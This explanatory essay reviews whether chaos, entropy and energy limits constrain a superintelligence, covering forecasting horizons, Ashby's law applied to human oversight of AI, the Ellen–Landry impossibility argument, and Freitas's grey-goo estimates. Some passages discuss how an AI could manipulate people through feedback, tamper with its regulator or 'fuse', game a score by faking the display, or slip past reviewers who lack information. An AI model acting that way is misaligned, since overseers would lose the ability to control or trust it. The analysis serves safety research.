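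Prediction errors do grow in many systems, but this doesn't mean the weaker side can expect to win. If a thousand forecasters guess at random, one of them may be right, but nobody knows beforehand which one to follow. Luck is also as likely to help the stronger side as the weaker, and it tends to average out over many contests, which is why the chess program in Gwern's example would almost always beat Carlsen over five games.

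A commenter objected to a different part of the post, its assumption that good people will create good AI and evil people will create evil AI. This assumes the alignment problem is already solved, when the worry is that well-meaning people will build a harmful AI by mistake, much as programmers write bugs. Having several competing AIs would then not be very reassuring, since all of them could be harmful.

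### How fast errors grow

Jeffrey Heninger made a more careful version of the argument in a series of essays for AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) begins with the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace's 1814 claim that a vast enough intelligence could calculate the whole future if it knew every force and the position of everything in nature. Heninger and Johnson reply that many systems are chaotic, so small uncertainties about them grow exponentially. Approximate knowledge of such a system's present state gives no useful forecast of its distant future, however intelligent the forecaster.

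The Lyapunov exponent, λ, measures how fast this happens. If two copies of a system start a tiny distance δ0 apart, the distance between them after a time t is roughly

δ0 × e^(λt)

and the system is chaotic if λ is positive. Strictly, λ is the average growth rate over a long time for a vanishingly small initial distance. The formula leads directly to a forecast horizon:

1. Let δ0 be the error in the first measurement and Δ the largest error the forecaster can tolerate.
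2. The forecast stops being useful at the time T when δ0 × e^(λT) = Δ.
3. Dividing by δ0 and taking logarithms gives T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ0).

The forecast horizon grows only with the logarithm of measurement precision, so better measurements extend it very little. Making them a million times more precise adds ln(1,000,000)/λ, or about 14/λ. If errors double every day, that is about 20 extra days, and another millionfold improvement would add only 20 more.

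Computing power does not appear in the formula. Once two rivals both have a good model of a chaotic system, the one with better sensors can predict further ahead, even if the other has a much bigger computer. The forum post's best point is that "superior observation" is one way for a weaker rival to win, though a superintelligence could presumably get good sensors too.

Chaos is connected to entropy in Shannon's sense of average uncertainty. Suppose an observer divides a system's possible states into small cells and records at regular intervals which cell the system is in. The entropy rate, also called the Kolmogorov–Sinai entropy, is the average new information per unit of time in a long record, using the division into cells that makes this average largest. A pendulum that swings regularly has an entropy rate of zero, because the record so far determines the rest.

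*Chaos and Stochastic Models in Physics* (2016) gives the Lyapunov exponent of a simple chaotic system, the Bernoulli shift, as ln 2. Each step of the shift doubles a number between 0 and 1 and drops any whole-number part. In binary, this deletes the first digit after the point and moves the others one place to the left. The entropy rate is therefore 1 bit per step, and someone who knows only the first 20 binary digits knows none of the remaining digits after 20 steps.

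Cecconi, Falcioni and Vulpiani show in *Complexity Characterization of Dynamical Systems Through Predictability* that this holds more generally. If errors grow in only one direction, an observer needs λ/ln 2 bits of new measurements per unit of time to keep track of the system. If they grow in several directions, the number of bits needed per unit of time equals the entropy rate.

### Twelve bounces of a pinball

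Heninger works through an example in AI Impacts' *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*. He imagines a flat, frictionless board with three round disks, each 2 centimetres in radius and at least 5 centimetres from the others. The player tries to keep a ball bouncing between them for as long as possible. Suppose the ball is off course by a small distance d:

1. It hits the disk at a slightly different point, where the surface faces a different way. The difference in angle is at least d/R, where R is the radius of the disk.
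2. The bounce doubles this, so the ball's direction is wrong by at least 2d/R.
3. After crossing the gap L to the next disk, the ball is off course by at least 2Ld/R. With L = 5 and R = 2, this is 5d.

The error grows at least fivefold per bounce, so λ is at least ln 5, or about 1.6 per bounce. If the player launches the ball with an error of 10^-10 metres, about the width of an atom, the error after 12 bounces is at least 5^12 times larger, or 2.4 centimetres. That is more than the radius of a disk, so a ball that should have hit the centre could miss entirely. With a launch error of a hundredth of a millimetre, fewer than five bounces would be predictable.

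Heninger concludes that even a superintelligence couldn't predict more than 12 bounces, because Heisenberg's uncertainty principle prevents precision finer than the size of an atom. That limit is wrong for an object as heavy as a pinball. For an 80-gram ball that takes a twentieth of a second between bounces, the quantum limit is closer to 10^-17 metres, which would allow about 22 bounces. Vibrating atoms in the disks would probably make the forecast fail sooner. The mistake barely affects his argument, though, because precision ten million times better adds only ten bounces.

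*You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* concludes that anyone who cannot predict what will happen cannot plan to do consistently well. But it acknowledges that professional pinball players do very well. They catch the ball with the flippers, send it up a ramp that scores points and returns it to them, and avoid the chaotic parts of the board. A commenter on the LessWrong version quoted Gwern as saying that professionals can play for days without losing a ball, and that their main limit is fatigue. The mathematics shows a limit on how well players can predict the ball's path, but their skill depends much more on controlling the ball.

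### How far ahead can anyone forecast the weather?

Weather is the best-studied chaotic system of practical importance. In 1966 the meteorologist Jule Charney and his colleagues reported that errors in an early model of the atmosphere doubled every five days, and estimated from this that forecasts could not be useful beyond about two weeks.

Three years later Edward Lorenz argued that even almost perfect measurements would leave a finite forecast horizon. Errors in small features, such as a single thundercloud, grow much faster than errors in large ones and then spread to larger scales, so measuring ever finer detail extends forecasts by less and less. If Lorenz was right, the formula with a constant λ overestimates how far ahead the weather can be predicted. A 2019 study found that reducing the initial errors of current forecasts tenfold would extend useful forecasts outside the tropics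 to about 15 days.

Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, challenged the two-week limit on weather forecasting. They used GraphCast, a model that Google DeepMind trained on past weather. For each of 732 starting times in 2020, they ran a forecast, compared it with what had happened, adjusted the starting conditions to reduce the error, and tried again. The final adjustments were about the size of ordinary measurement errors and cut the average error at ten days by 86%. In 61 forecasts, which they optimized over a longer period, some skill remained after 33 days.

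Nobody could use this method for a real forecast, because it requires knowing the weather that followed. Vonich and Hakim claim only that better starting conditions exist, and that the atmosphere may therefore be more predictable than people thought. However, the adjustments might improve the forecasts by compensating for flaws in GraphCast. When they gave the same adjusted starting conditions to Pangu-Weather, a model from Huawei, the error after four days fell by only 21%, compared with 62% in GraphCast.

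*Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, Vonich and Hakim's 2026 follow-up, increases this doubt. They left the starting conditions alone and adjusted GraphCast itself to fit each stretch of weather. This reduced the error over ten days by 76%, almost as much as the 79% they got from adjusting the starting conditions. A close fit to a known outcome therefore doesn't show that the starting conditions were more accurate. In another test, they kept changes to the starting conditions only if these also improved Pangu-Weather's forecasts. The reduction in GraphCast's error from adjusting the starting conditions alone then fell from 79% to 31%. They now say they are less certain that their 30-day result shows a longer natural limit.

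When researchers make tiny changes to the starting conditions of AI weather models, the changes grow, but without the very rapid early growth that Lorenz's theory predicts. Vonich and Hakim suggested that small errors might matter less in the real atmosphere than meteorologists believe. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) offers a better-supported explanation, that the training data leave out small, fast motions.

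They tested this on a set of equations with 8 slow variables, which stand for large weather patterns, and 256 fast ones. A neural network given only the slow variables, at widely spaced times, forecast them well. A network of the same design given the full data reproduced the rapid growth of errors, but its forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse. Pangu-Weather shows a similar pattern. The version that forecasts in one-day steps is useful for 9.3 days and the version that uses one-hour steps for 2.0 days, though the hourly version also takes 24 times as many steps, each of which can add error.

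Hassanzadeh and colleagues also trained networks to predict the weather backwards in time. One network could reconstruct the large-scale weather up to 6.5 days into the past, compared with 9.1 days into the future, and the past was consistently harder to predict. Backward prediction should be nearly impossible in a system with friction, because reversing friction makes small errors grow very quickly. But the networks track broad patterns, which are less irreversible than the full atmosphere, so the result doesn't conflict with the second law.

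Newer AI models that generate many possible forecasts have not settled how predictable the atmosphere is. Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026), in *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*, tested four such models on one starting date and found that they did not reproduce the rapid early growth of small errors well. A limit of about two weeks on forecasting day-to-day weather therefore still looks plausible, and AI models have not clearly beaten it in real forecasts.

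An older estimate held that forecasting the weather from past records would take about 10^30 years of data, but AI models do it well with about 40 years. The estimate assumed that forecasters would search the records for a day almost identical to today, whereas neural networks learn general patterns. Anyone who claims that a task has a low limit should therefore check that the limit doesn't apply only to one method.

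### Doing well without long forecasts

Most safety researchers don't find the argument reassuring, and the simplest reason is that people face the same limits on prediction. *Chaos Alone Is No Bar to Superintelligence* points out that if chaos made effective planning impossible, humans could not plan effectively either. To show that an AI could not do much better than people, someone would have to argue that people have already found nearly all the useful regularities in the world, which is hard to believe while science and technology are still advancing.

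*AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (AI Impacts, 2023) discusses an argument by the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman that intelligence gives less of an advantage in pursuing long-term goals, where people have to rely on rules of thumb. Barak and Edelman cite Swedish data in which mayors, members of parliament and chief executives had lower cognitive ability than doctors, lawyers and economists, and they conclude that humans with the help of narrow AI could compete with a superintelligence. AI Impacts thinks this conclusion is probably wrong, because people are bad at many things that are not inherently unpredictable, and good rules of thumb are themselves hard to find.

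An AI can also observe a chaotic system and correct it as it goes. Suppose a machine can measure the position of Heninger's pinball to within a tenth of a millimetre after every bounce and nudge it back on course. The error grows to perhaps half a millimetre before the next correction, so the machine can keep the ball close to its path indefinitely. With this feedback, a fairly ordinary camera allows better control of the ball than an atomically precise launch without feedback. Fusion reactors already work in a similar way, using fast control systems that aren't especially sophisticated to hold chaotic plasma in place.

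Feedback works only if corrections come before the errors grow too large to fix. AI Impacts notes that people can partly control the weather, for example by seeding clouds, but would have to adjust their efforts every day.

Other plans don't need much prediction. Someone who carries an umbrella can cope whether or not it rains, and a casino makes money without predicting individual spins of the roulette wheel. In a LessWrong discussion of *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, a commenter expected an AI to choose plans like these, which don't rely on unpredictable events. Heninger and Johnson accept that the statistics of a chaotic system are often predictable, though in some systems the statistics themselves change unpredictably.

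An AI might also make its surroundings more predictable. A double pendulum normally swings chaotically, but rapidly vibrating its base can hold it upright. A pinball player who cared only about the score could steer the ball with a magnet, reprogram the machine or fake a photograph of the display. One commenter listed nine such tricks, none of which chaos prevents. Another remarked that an AI only needs to outperform humans, which doesn't require overcoming the limits of physics.

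But people can use feedback too. A commenter on Heninger and Johnson's essay noted that defenders who observe and react quickly can undo the effects of a distant AI's actions, even if they are much less intelligent. They can also make random choices that the AI cannot foresee. This offers more hope than the lucky guess in the forum post, but only if the defenders notice what is happening and can still respond.

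### Plans that allow no feedback

Chaos rules out some of the more extravagant stories about superintelligence. AI Impacts describes one in which an AI locked in a box says something that slightly changes the tone of voice its listener uses with the next person. This starts a chain of events that no human could follow, ending with factories that can kill everyone. Somewhere in such a chain, a chaotic process would make the next step unpredictable. AI Impacts adds that few people's concerns about AI depend on this story.

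Human brains would be one obstacle to prediction. AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023) reviews evidence of both chaotic and orderly behaviour at many scales, from single nerve cells to road traffic. Researchers disagree about whether the normal electrical activity of the whole brain is chaotic. The evidence of chaos is clearer for epileptic seizures, during which uncertainty doubles every 0.3 to 0.5 seconds. If uncertainty grew as quickly during ordinary thinking, a brain scan a million times more precise would extend a forecast by only 6 to 10 seconds.

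An AI therefore probably couldn't work out a long conversation in advance by simulating the other person's brain. AI Impacts concludes that people may be harder to manipulate than some fear, but it has not checked how effective the best human brainwashing is. A commenter replied that people manipulate each other all the time without simulating brains. Like a good salesperson, an AI could watch how someone reacts and adjust what it says next.

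Cutting off an AI's feedback could therefore be a useful safety measure. If the AI loses contact with a chaotic system, it soon can't predict the effects of its actions there, so a plan that has to run for months without observation or correction is likely to fail. An AI with internet access and people willing to help it doesn't have this problem.

The limit also matters for untested designs. In the pinball discussion, two commenters disagreed about how much an AI could do before it needed a laboratory. One argued that an AI could not use computation alone to design a virus that would kill everyone, and would need many laboratory experiments because a virus evolves as it spreads and people lack much of the relevant data. The other answered that scientists can already design an mRNA vaccine in two days, though testing and producing it may take a year or more.

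An AI would need to run experiments partly because it lacks data that it cannot get by thinking harder. Experiments take time, materials and equipment, which could slow the AI down and give people a chance to notice what it is doing, unless it already controls a laboratory or can persuade someone to do the work.

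## Entropy limits on control, by AI and of AI

An AI that uses feedback can manage systems it cannot predict, but feedback also has limits. W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist who helped found cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things, described one in the 1950s. Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd proved another in 2000. Some writers use such results to argue that physics restricts what an AI can do to the world, and others use them to argue that people cannot keep control of an AI more complex than themselves.

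### Ashby's law of requisite variety

A regulator keeps some outcome steady despite disturbances, as a thermostat does with room temperature. Ashby used the word "variety" for the number of different states something can take. His law of requisite variety holds that a regulator needs at least as many different responses as there are disturbances to cancel.

Suppose that the wind pushes a boat either left or right, and the person steering wants to go straight:

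| | Steer left | Steer right |
|---|---|---|
| Wind pushes left | Far off course to the left | Straight |
| Wind pushes right | Straight | Far off course to the right |

Someone who can steer a boat both left and right can keep it straight in either wind. If the rudder is stuck to the left, the boat goes straight in one wind and far off course in the other, so the outcome varies as much as the wind does.

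Principia Cybernetica's *The Law of Requisite Variety* gives the law as

V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − K

where V(E), V(D) and V(R) are the varieties of the outcomes, the disturbances and the regulator's responses, all measured in bits. K is the variety that passive protection removes, such as a heavy keel that keeps the boat steady. With two winds, two rudder positions and no keel, the minimum is 1 − 1 − 0 = 0 bits. With the rudder stuck, it is 1 bit.

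The law of requisite variety assumes that the same response to two different disturbances leads to two different outcomes. When one response can handle many disturbances, a regulator needs far fewer responses. Ashby (1958), in *Requisite Variety and Its Implications for the Control of Complex Systems*, connected the law to a theorem by Shannon on how much noise a correction channel can remove from a message.

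### What one bit of feedback can do

A regulator also needs to know which disturbance it is facing. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, compared open-loop control, which acts without looking at the system, with closed-loop control, which uses feedback. They proved that

ΔH_closed ≤ ΔH_open + I

where ΔH_closed is the entropy that a controller with feedback removes from the system, ΔH_open is the most that any open-loop action could remove, and I is the mutual information between the controller and the system's starting state. Each bit the controller learns can remove at most one extra bit of entropy.

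Their example is a single bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The controller can leave it alone or flip it.

1. A controller that doesn't look can't improve matters. Flipped or not, the bit is still equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the controller removes no entropy.
2. A controller that looks can flip the bit only when it is 1. The bit always ends up as 0, so the controller has learned one bit and removed one bit.
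3. If its sensor is wrong 11% of the time, the controller learns only half a bit. The bit ends up as 0 in 89% of cases, and the controller has removed half a bit.

A controller that could reset the bit to 0 whatever its value, as in Landauer's erasure, would need no information at all.

*Open Problems on Information and Feedback Controlled Systems* (2012) makes clear that the bound applies to one round of measuring and acting. A controller that keeps measuring can keep removing entropy. Touchette and Lloyd simulated this with a chaotic equation in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*. From step 50, the controller made small adjustments that held the value near 0.7355. When they switched the controller off at step 150, the chaos returned immediately.

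### Do these results limit what an AI can do?

The self-published essay *The Physics of Agency, Part 4* (2025) proposes a "law of control work", under which exerting C bits of control takes at least C × kT ln 2 of energy. The essay concludes that agency is never free. That is true of any AI that discards information as it works, but the minimum is tiny. Suppose that an AI makes a megabyte of decisions:

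1. A megabyte is 8 million bits.
2. At room temperature, the Landauer limit is 2.9 × 10^-21 joules per bit.
3. Multiplying them gives about 2 × 10^-14 joules.

The human brain uses that much energy in about a millionth of a billionth of a second. Real computers need far more than the minimum, but even their energy use doesn't limit how large a decision's effects can be, because the energy for those effects comes from elsewhere. One bit can determine whether a 1-gigawatt power station runs, and the station's fuel then supplies a billion joules every second. Similarly, an AI could place an order with a factory, make a trade or persuade somebody to act, and machines, markets and people would supply the energy.

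The Touchette–Lloyd bound also restricts control less than it appears to. Suppose a 50-bit password protects a machine that can wipe a disk holding a million random bits. An AI that guesses the password has about one chance in 10^15 of being right, so on average it removes about a billionth of a bit of entropy. An AI that knows the password removes a million bits, although it has learned only 50. The theorem still holds, because Touchette and Lloyd define the open-loop term as the best result from any starting situation, including one where the guess is certain to be right. Small amounts of knowledge can therefore have very large effects wherever something works like a lock. Scientific knowledge can have large effects too. A few pages on how to make ammonia contain very little information compared with the fertilizer industry built on it.

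Entropy is a poor measure of harm. Touchette and Lloyd say that control requires more than limiting a system's entropy. Destruction often doesn't require reducing entropy, and a bomb, for example, increases the entropy of a building.

A defender of the limit could answer that building something complicated takes a lot of information about materials and surroundings. As with forecasting, this mainly constrains an AI that is cut off from the world, since one with internet access can receive millions of bits per second.

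The forum post *Entropy production partially solves the Strawberry Problem* proposes a safety constraint on AI: entropy production in the AI's region must stay close to what it would have been if the AI had done nothing. The problem, posed by Yudkowsky, is how to get a very capable AI to make two strawberries that are identical down to their cells without doing anything disruptive in the process. The post conjectures that useful tasks need a much smaller entropy budget than a catastrophe would.

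This proposal also faces the problem that a decision's energy is a poor measure of its effects. Human bodies and human energy use together release about 21 terawatts of heat, less than 0.02% of what the Earth radiates, so killing everyone would hardly change the planet's total entropy production. The budget would have to be extremely tight to rule that out, and an AI would have to stay within it while doing useful work. A commenter added that chaos makes it hard to calculate what would have happened without the AI, and the author replied that a reasonable approximation would do. The author also suggests using an AI's entropy production to cap how much searching it can do, but concedes that this cap is many orders of magnitude above what today's computers achieve.

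### Can people control an AI more complex than they are?

Ashby's law seems to imply that people have little hope of controlling a complicated AI. A language model that writes 1,000 words, choosing each from a vocabulary of 100,000, has about 16,600 bits of variety. A reviewer who can only approve or reject the text has one bit, which seems to leave nearly all of the model's behaviour uncontrolled.

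But the law counts only disturbances that matter to the goal. If the reviewer's goal is to stop harmful text from getting out, most differences between texts are irrelevant, and rejection works equally well against every harmful one. Similarly, a fuse has only two states, intact and blown, but it stops dangerous currents whatever their cause. Principia Cybernetica gives the example of a bacterium that copes with a complex environment just by moving randomly more or less often.

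A designer can also limit a system's options in advance. Unless it finds a way around the restriction, a program with read-only access to a database cannot corrupt the records with any query, however clever, so nobody has to plan a response to each one.

People who doubt that humans can keep control can reasonably reply that a general-purpose AI is valuable because it can do things nobody listed beforehand. Restrictions make it less useful, so companies have a reason to loosen them. A capable AI might also disable the fuse. Ashby's law assumes a fixed set of outcomes for each disturbance and response, and an AI that can tamper with its regulator changes them. Tampering is a serious worry, but it depends on what the AI can do and what it is trying to achieve, and even an AI with less variety than its overseers could do it.

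The Touchette–Lloyd bound points to a more practical difficulty, the reviewer's need for information. If half of the texts are harmful and the reviewer misjudges 11% of them, the reviewer gets half a bit of useful information per text. A reviewer who cannot tell harmful texts from harmless ones gets none, and can do no better than approve everything or reject everything. As AI work becomes harder for people to understand, lack of information could severely limit oversight, although better checking tools would loosen this limit.

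### Ellen and Landry's impossibility argument

Remmelt Ellen, a coordinator of the research programme AI Safety Camp, argues that no method could ever keep a self-sufficient AI under control. He credits the technical reasoning in *The Control Problem: Unsolved or Unsolvable?* to Forrest Landry. The argument concerns AI that can maintain and reproduce all of its own machinery without people, which no present system can do. It has four main steps:

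1. Such an AI would have a huge number of physical parts, all affecting their surroundings. Its control system could detect and correct only a small share of those effects.
2. Some of the uncorrected effects would happen to help the parts that caused them to survive or multiply.
3. Those parts would become more common, as in natural selection, and would gradually change the environment to suit themselves.
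4. Machines need different conditions from people, so the Earth would eventually become uninhabitable for us.

Supporters call this process substrate-needs convergence, where the substrate is the material the AI is made of. *Substrate Needs Convergence*, a series of posts explaining the theory, concludes that the only way to be safe from such an AI is not to build it.

The argument doesn't depend on the AI wanting anything harmful. One commenter asked why the outcome was logically necessary, given that machines could use the rest of the solar system. Ellen answered that the commenter was thinking of robots making explicit plans, whereas the theory is about side effects that the machines mostly don't track.

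The first step resembles Ashby's law and has the same weakness. A control system only has to correct those effects of an AI that threaten people. An air conditioner keeps a room comfortable without tracking any of its roughly 10^27 air molecules. An AI that cared about human survival could monitor temperature, air quality and known poisons, and shut down whatever was making them worse. Ellen's side can reply that nobody will have thought to monitor some dangers. That is probably true, but it doesn't show that an AI could never notice such a danger in time.

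The second and third steps require parts that vary and pass their variations on. Machines could make such inherited variation very rare in software. If an AI checks every copy of its code against a 256-bit checksum, a random error has about one chance in 10^77 of going undetected. Supporters answer that selection would also act on hardware and on the way parts interact, and that restraint would protect people only if it held across virtually the whole population of machines. The human body is evidence for both sides. It usually keeps tens of trillions of cells from multiplying in ways that harm it for decades, though cancer shows that the controls can fail.

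The theory places the outcome in "the long term", which could mean a few decades or millions of years. The difference matters because a process that took millions of years would give people, and any AI that wanted to help them, a long time to respond, while one that took a few decades would be an emergency.

Ellen and Landry make a reasonable case that restraint in a self-sufficient AI would need permanent upkeep and that a failure might be irreversible, which is a good reason for caution about building one. The claim that control is impossible in principle is much stronger and would require a proof that every possible control system eventually fails. Landry also appeals to Rice's theorem, which implies that no single procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether it will behave in a given way. But engineers don't need such a procedure, because they can prove things about particular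 programs that they design to be easy to check.

### "Ethical entropy"

Fadli (2025), in *The Second Law of Intelligence*, tries to connect the loss of control to thermodynamics more directly. He proposes that an AI's "ethical entropy" increases unless people keep doing "alignment work" to correct it, and says that the analogy with physics is "not merely metaphorical". He defines the quantity as

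S = −Σ p(g) ln p(g)

where p(g) is the probability that the AI pursues goal g. Because the formula uses natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, which equals 1.44 bits. The proposed law is dS/dt = σ − γ, where σ is the rate at which ethical entropy arises and γ is the rate of alignment work.

The formula measures how mixed an AI's goals are, not how bad they are, so an AI that always tries to kill everyone has an ethical entropy of zero, the same as one that always does what people intended. Fadli acknowledges that zero means perfect alignment only if the single goal is the intended one, but this undermines his description of ethical entropy as a measure of divergence from intended goals. If an AI that split its time evenly between a good goal and a bad one began pursuing only the bad one, its ethical entropy would fall by 0.69 nats.

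He argues that the entropy S rises because training involves random noise, and because there are far more ways for a model to be misaligned than aligned. But noise can't always raise S, since S is at its maximum when all goals are equally likely, and any change from there lowers it. Training is also not a random walk through all possible models. Once training ends, a model's parameters stay the same until somebody changes them, so this mechanism cannot make a finished model drift.

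Fadli's simulation solves the proposed equation numerically, with and without alignment work, starting from an entropy of 0.32 nats. Entropy rises to 1.69 nats without alignment work and falls to zero with it. The simulation does not test the law, because these results follow from the equation itself and no language model was used.

A second paper, *Entropy-Based Measurement of Value Drift and Alignment Work in Large Language Models* (Fadli, 2025), does use real models. Fadli collected 100 answers to each of 100 prompts and had a trained classifier sort them into five types: helpful and aligned, helpful but misaligned, rightly refusing, wrongly refusing, and off-topic. He then calculated the entropy of the mix of types. Less-aligned models averaged 0.70 nats, and their more-aligned counterparts averaged 0.12.

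This quantity is defined and measurable, which makes it better than a metaphor, but it doesn't measure how ethical a model is. A model that gives a good answer half the time and a justified refusal the other half scores 0.69 nats, almost the same as the less-aligned models, while one that always gives a harmful answer scores zero. For two of the four model families, Fadli had no access to a version without safety training and used older models instead.

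The evidence for steady drift is weaker still. The paper reports that entropy in the less-aligned models rose by about 0.013 nats per step in runs of 1,000 steps, which would add up to 13 nats. But the maximum for five types of answer is ln 5, or 1.61 nats, and a model starting at zero would reach it after about 124 steps. In the paper's own chatbot test, entropy rose by 0.36 nats over 500 interactions, about an eighteenth of that rate. According to the methods section, Fadli assumed a constant rate for the less-aligned models. He then calculated the "alignment work" by subtracting one rate of change from another, so it isn't physical work and has no value in joules.

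Fadli accepts that five types of answer may not capture strategic deception and that live systems need testing. In his first paper, he also accepts that the law might not apply to provably aligned systems. His advice to keep checking a model's behaviour after release is sensible, but it doesn't depend on a second law.

*Control Entropy* extends Fadli's work by treating people's loss of control over AI as a physical process subject to Landauer's principle. It claims that recovering the lost information would take more thermodynamic work than human minds can supply. The Landauer limit doesn't support this. Even for 10^15 bits, the minimum work is about 3 millionths of a joule, which a brain uses in a fraction of a microsecond. People lose track of complicated systems because they lack time, attention and access.

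Others use the word "entropy" more cautiously. *Intelligence Entropy Principle and the ADE Stability Engineering Framework* (2026) calls its version an engineering principle, not a physical law, and warns that confusing the two would lead people to expect precise measurements.

Loss of human control can also be measured without entropy. RAND's *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* tracks decisive coalitions, the groups whose agreement is enough to settle a decision. It considers how these coalitions are distributed, how small they can be and who belongs to them. On a board of five that decides by majority, any three members are a decisive coalition. If AI systems held three of the seats, they could settle every question without any human votes. The model also covers AI control of the agenda, where people keep all the votes but an AI affects which options reach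 them.

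## Energy limits on self-replicating machines

Ellen and Landry expect self-sufficient machines to displace people gradually. An older fear is that much smaller machines could do so within days. In his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, the engineer Eric Drexler imagined replicators, tiny machines that build copies of themselves from whatever is around them. In University of Toronto Magazine's summary of the scenario, replicators run on sunlight, spread on the wind and consume every living thing, leaving a "grey goo". Yudkowsky has suggested that a superintelligence might kill everyone with something similar.

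Self-replicating machines would need energy and give off heat. Robert Freitas, a nanotechnology researcher, used these facts to estimate how quickly the machines could consume the biosphere. Cannell makes the more sweeping claim that living cells already use energy so efficiently that no artificial replicator could greatly improve on them.

### Twenty months at four degrees

Freitas (2000) first calculates what would happen if heat were no obstacle, in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*. The smallest replicator he considers plausible has about 70 million atoms and might copy itself in 100 seconds. One such machine and its copies, multiplying exponentially, would use up the carbon in all living things in about two hours. Replicators drifting on the wind from a single site would take a month to cover the Earth, or 40 minutes if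 released at a million sites. A shortage of sulphur could make copying up to 41 times slower, though a different design might need less sulphur.

Heat is harder to avoid. Freitas's best-known figure comes from a short calculation:

1. All living things together have a mass of about 5 × 10^15 kilograms.
2. Building a kilogram of replicators releases about 100 megajoules of heat, if the chemistry is as wasteful as Freitas expects. For the whole biosphere that makes 5 × 10^23 joules.
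3. In Freitas's simple model, which leaves out the greenhouse effect, warming the planet from 281 to 285 kelvin lets it radiate about 10^16 watts more.
4. Dividing 5 × 10^23 joules by 10^16 watts gives 5 × 10^7 seconds, or about 20 months.

Replicators that worked faster would make the planet hotter. The same formula gives the other rows of this table:

| Warming | Extra heat | Time at 100 megajoules per kilogram | Time at 0.1 megajoules per kilogram |
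|---|---|---|---|
| 4 °C | 1 × 10^16 watts | 20 months | 14 hours |
| 19 °C | 5 × 10^16 watts | 4 months | 3 hours |
| 92 °C (water boils) | 4 × 10^17 watts | 16 days | 23 minutes |

The last column uses Drexler's estimate for chemistry in which nearly every step is reversible. Freitas says that no known design comes close to this, and that a machine able to digest every kind of living thing would probably be wasteful. He may well be right, but the 20-month figure depends on that engineering judgement, because the laws of thermodynamics alone would allow a far shorter time.

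The figure also looks too high on Freitas's own assumptions. The 100 megajoules apply to each kilogram of finished replicator, and he estimates elsewhere that the biosphere has only enough carbon for about 1.2 × 10^15 kilograms of replicators. That cuts the time to between four and five months. Considering the energy supply gives a similar answer. Burning all living things would release only about 10^23 joules, a fifth of what step 2 requires, and replicators that got the rest from sunlight would add little new heat. However, Freitas notes that a more realistic figure for how well the Earth radiates heat would add about 40% to the time. Together, these corrections give roughly six months.

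### Speed against concealment

Heat would make fast replicators detectable early. If they copied themselves every 100 seconds, they would produce enough heat to warm the planet by 19 °C when their mass was only 0.001% of that of all living things, about 17 doublings before the two masses were equal.

Replicators could avoid detection by slowing down. The Earth currently takes in about 1 watt per square metre more than it radiates, an imbalance that scientists can measure. If replicators kept their own heat below that level, which is about 5 × 10^14 watts in total, they would take about six years to release 10^23 joules. Going even slower would give plants more time to grow back. Freitas estimates that replicators would have to remove between 0.4% and 10% of the biosphere each year to outpace regrowth.

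The oceans could absorb all of this heat while warming by only a few hundredths of a degree. Freitas argues, however, that the replicators would sit on vegetation under a layer of still air, so the heat would warm the air near the ground first. He left a detailed analysis of air mixing for later work.

Freitas says that 20 months is enough warning to mount a defence, which helps only if somebody is watching and has one ready. He therefore recommends constant infrared monitoring by satellite, a long-term research programme on countermeasures, and an immediate international moratorium on building artificial replicators that can forage for themselves. Freitas and Merkle (2004) were warier of bans, arguing in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* that attempts to block molecular nanotechnology in general would fail and would mainly slow down the responsible groups working on defences.

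### Replicators that run on sunlight

The heat limit hardly applies to replicators that run on sunlight, most of which would have become heat anyway. Freitas considers two kinds.

One kind of self-replicating machine would grow over bare ground and rock, like lichen. The supply of sunlight would limit how fast it could grow. Even if it covered all the world's land and captured 30% of the visible light, it would need about 2.6 years to match the mass of the biosphere.

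The other is airborne dust that takes its carbon from carbon dioxide. Freitas calculates that it could block out the sun in two days, going from 1% dimming to complete darkness in the last three and a half hours. The dust would weigh about 4 × 10^11 kilograms, less than a ten-thousandth of the mass of living things. Building it would take about as much energy as the Earth absorbs from the sun in five minutes.

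Since heat would give little warning, Freitas relies on particle detectors, which he thinks could find the dust much earlier. To remove it, he proposes tiny flying robots carrying nets, stored at a million sites around the world. This defence would need nanotechnology about as advanced as the dust.

Yudkowsky and Soares cite this scenario in *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, an online supplement to their 2025 book. They write that the machines could black out the sky in under three days while also consuming the biosphere. Freitas's calculation for the dust doesn't include consuming the biosphere. The dust would take its carbon from the air, and would need another 72 days to use up the carbon remaining there.

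Yudkowsky and Soares are right that Freitas's figures are not a firm limit in either direction. About 99% of each dust particle is shielding against ultraviolet light, because Freitas assumed that a single broken chemical bond would disable the machine. They consider that assumption false. They suggest that the true minimum time for replicators to consume the biosphere could be three hours or thirty days, but almost certainly not three years.

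### How efficient are cells?

Cannell's argument would apply to every kind of replicator. In *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, he says that cells copy DNA and rearrange matter using close to the minimum possible energy, and that energy efficiency is the dominant constraint on machines of this size. He concludes that no superintelligence will ever build nanotechnology that does significantly better. The forum question *Does biology reliably find the global maximum, or at least get close?* quotes a fuller version, in which he says that evolution reliably finds Pareto-optimal designs, meaning designs in which nothing can improve without something else getting worse.

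Measured energy use partly supports this claim. ATP, the cell's main fuel molecule, releases about 8 × 10^-20 joules when it breaks down, about 28 times the Landauer limit at body temperature. Copying one letter of DNA means choosing among four options (2 bits) and uses the equivalent of two ATP molecules. Adding one amino acid to a protein means choosing among 20 (4.3 bits) and uses about four.

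| Step | Energy used | Landauer limit for the choice | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy one DNA letter | 1.7 × 10^-19 joules | 6 × 10^-21 joules | 28 |
| Add one amino acid | 3.3 × 10^-19 joules | 1.3 × 10^-20 joules | 26 |

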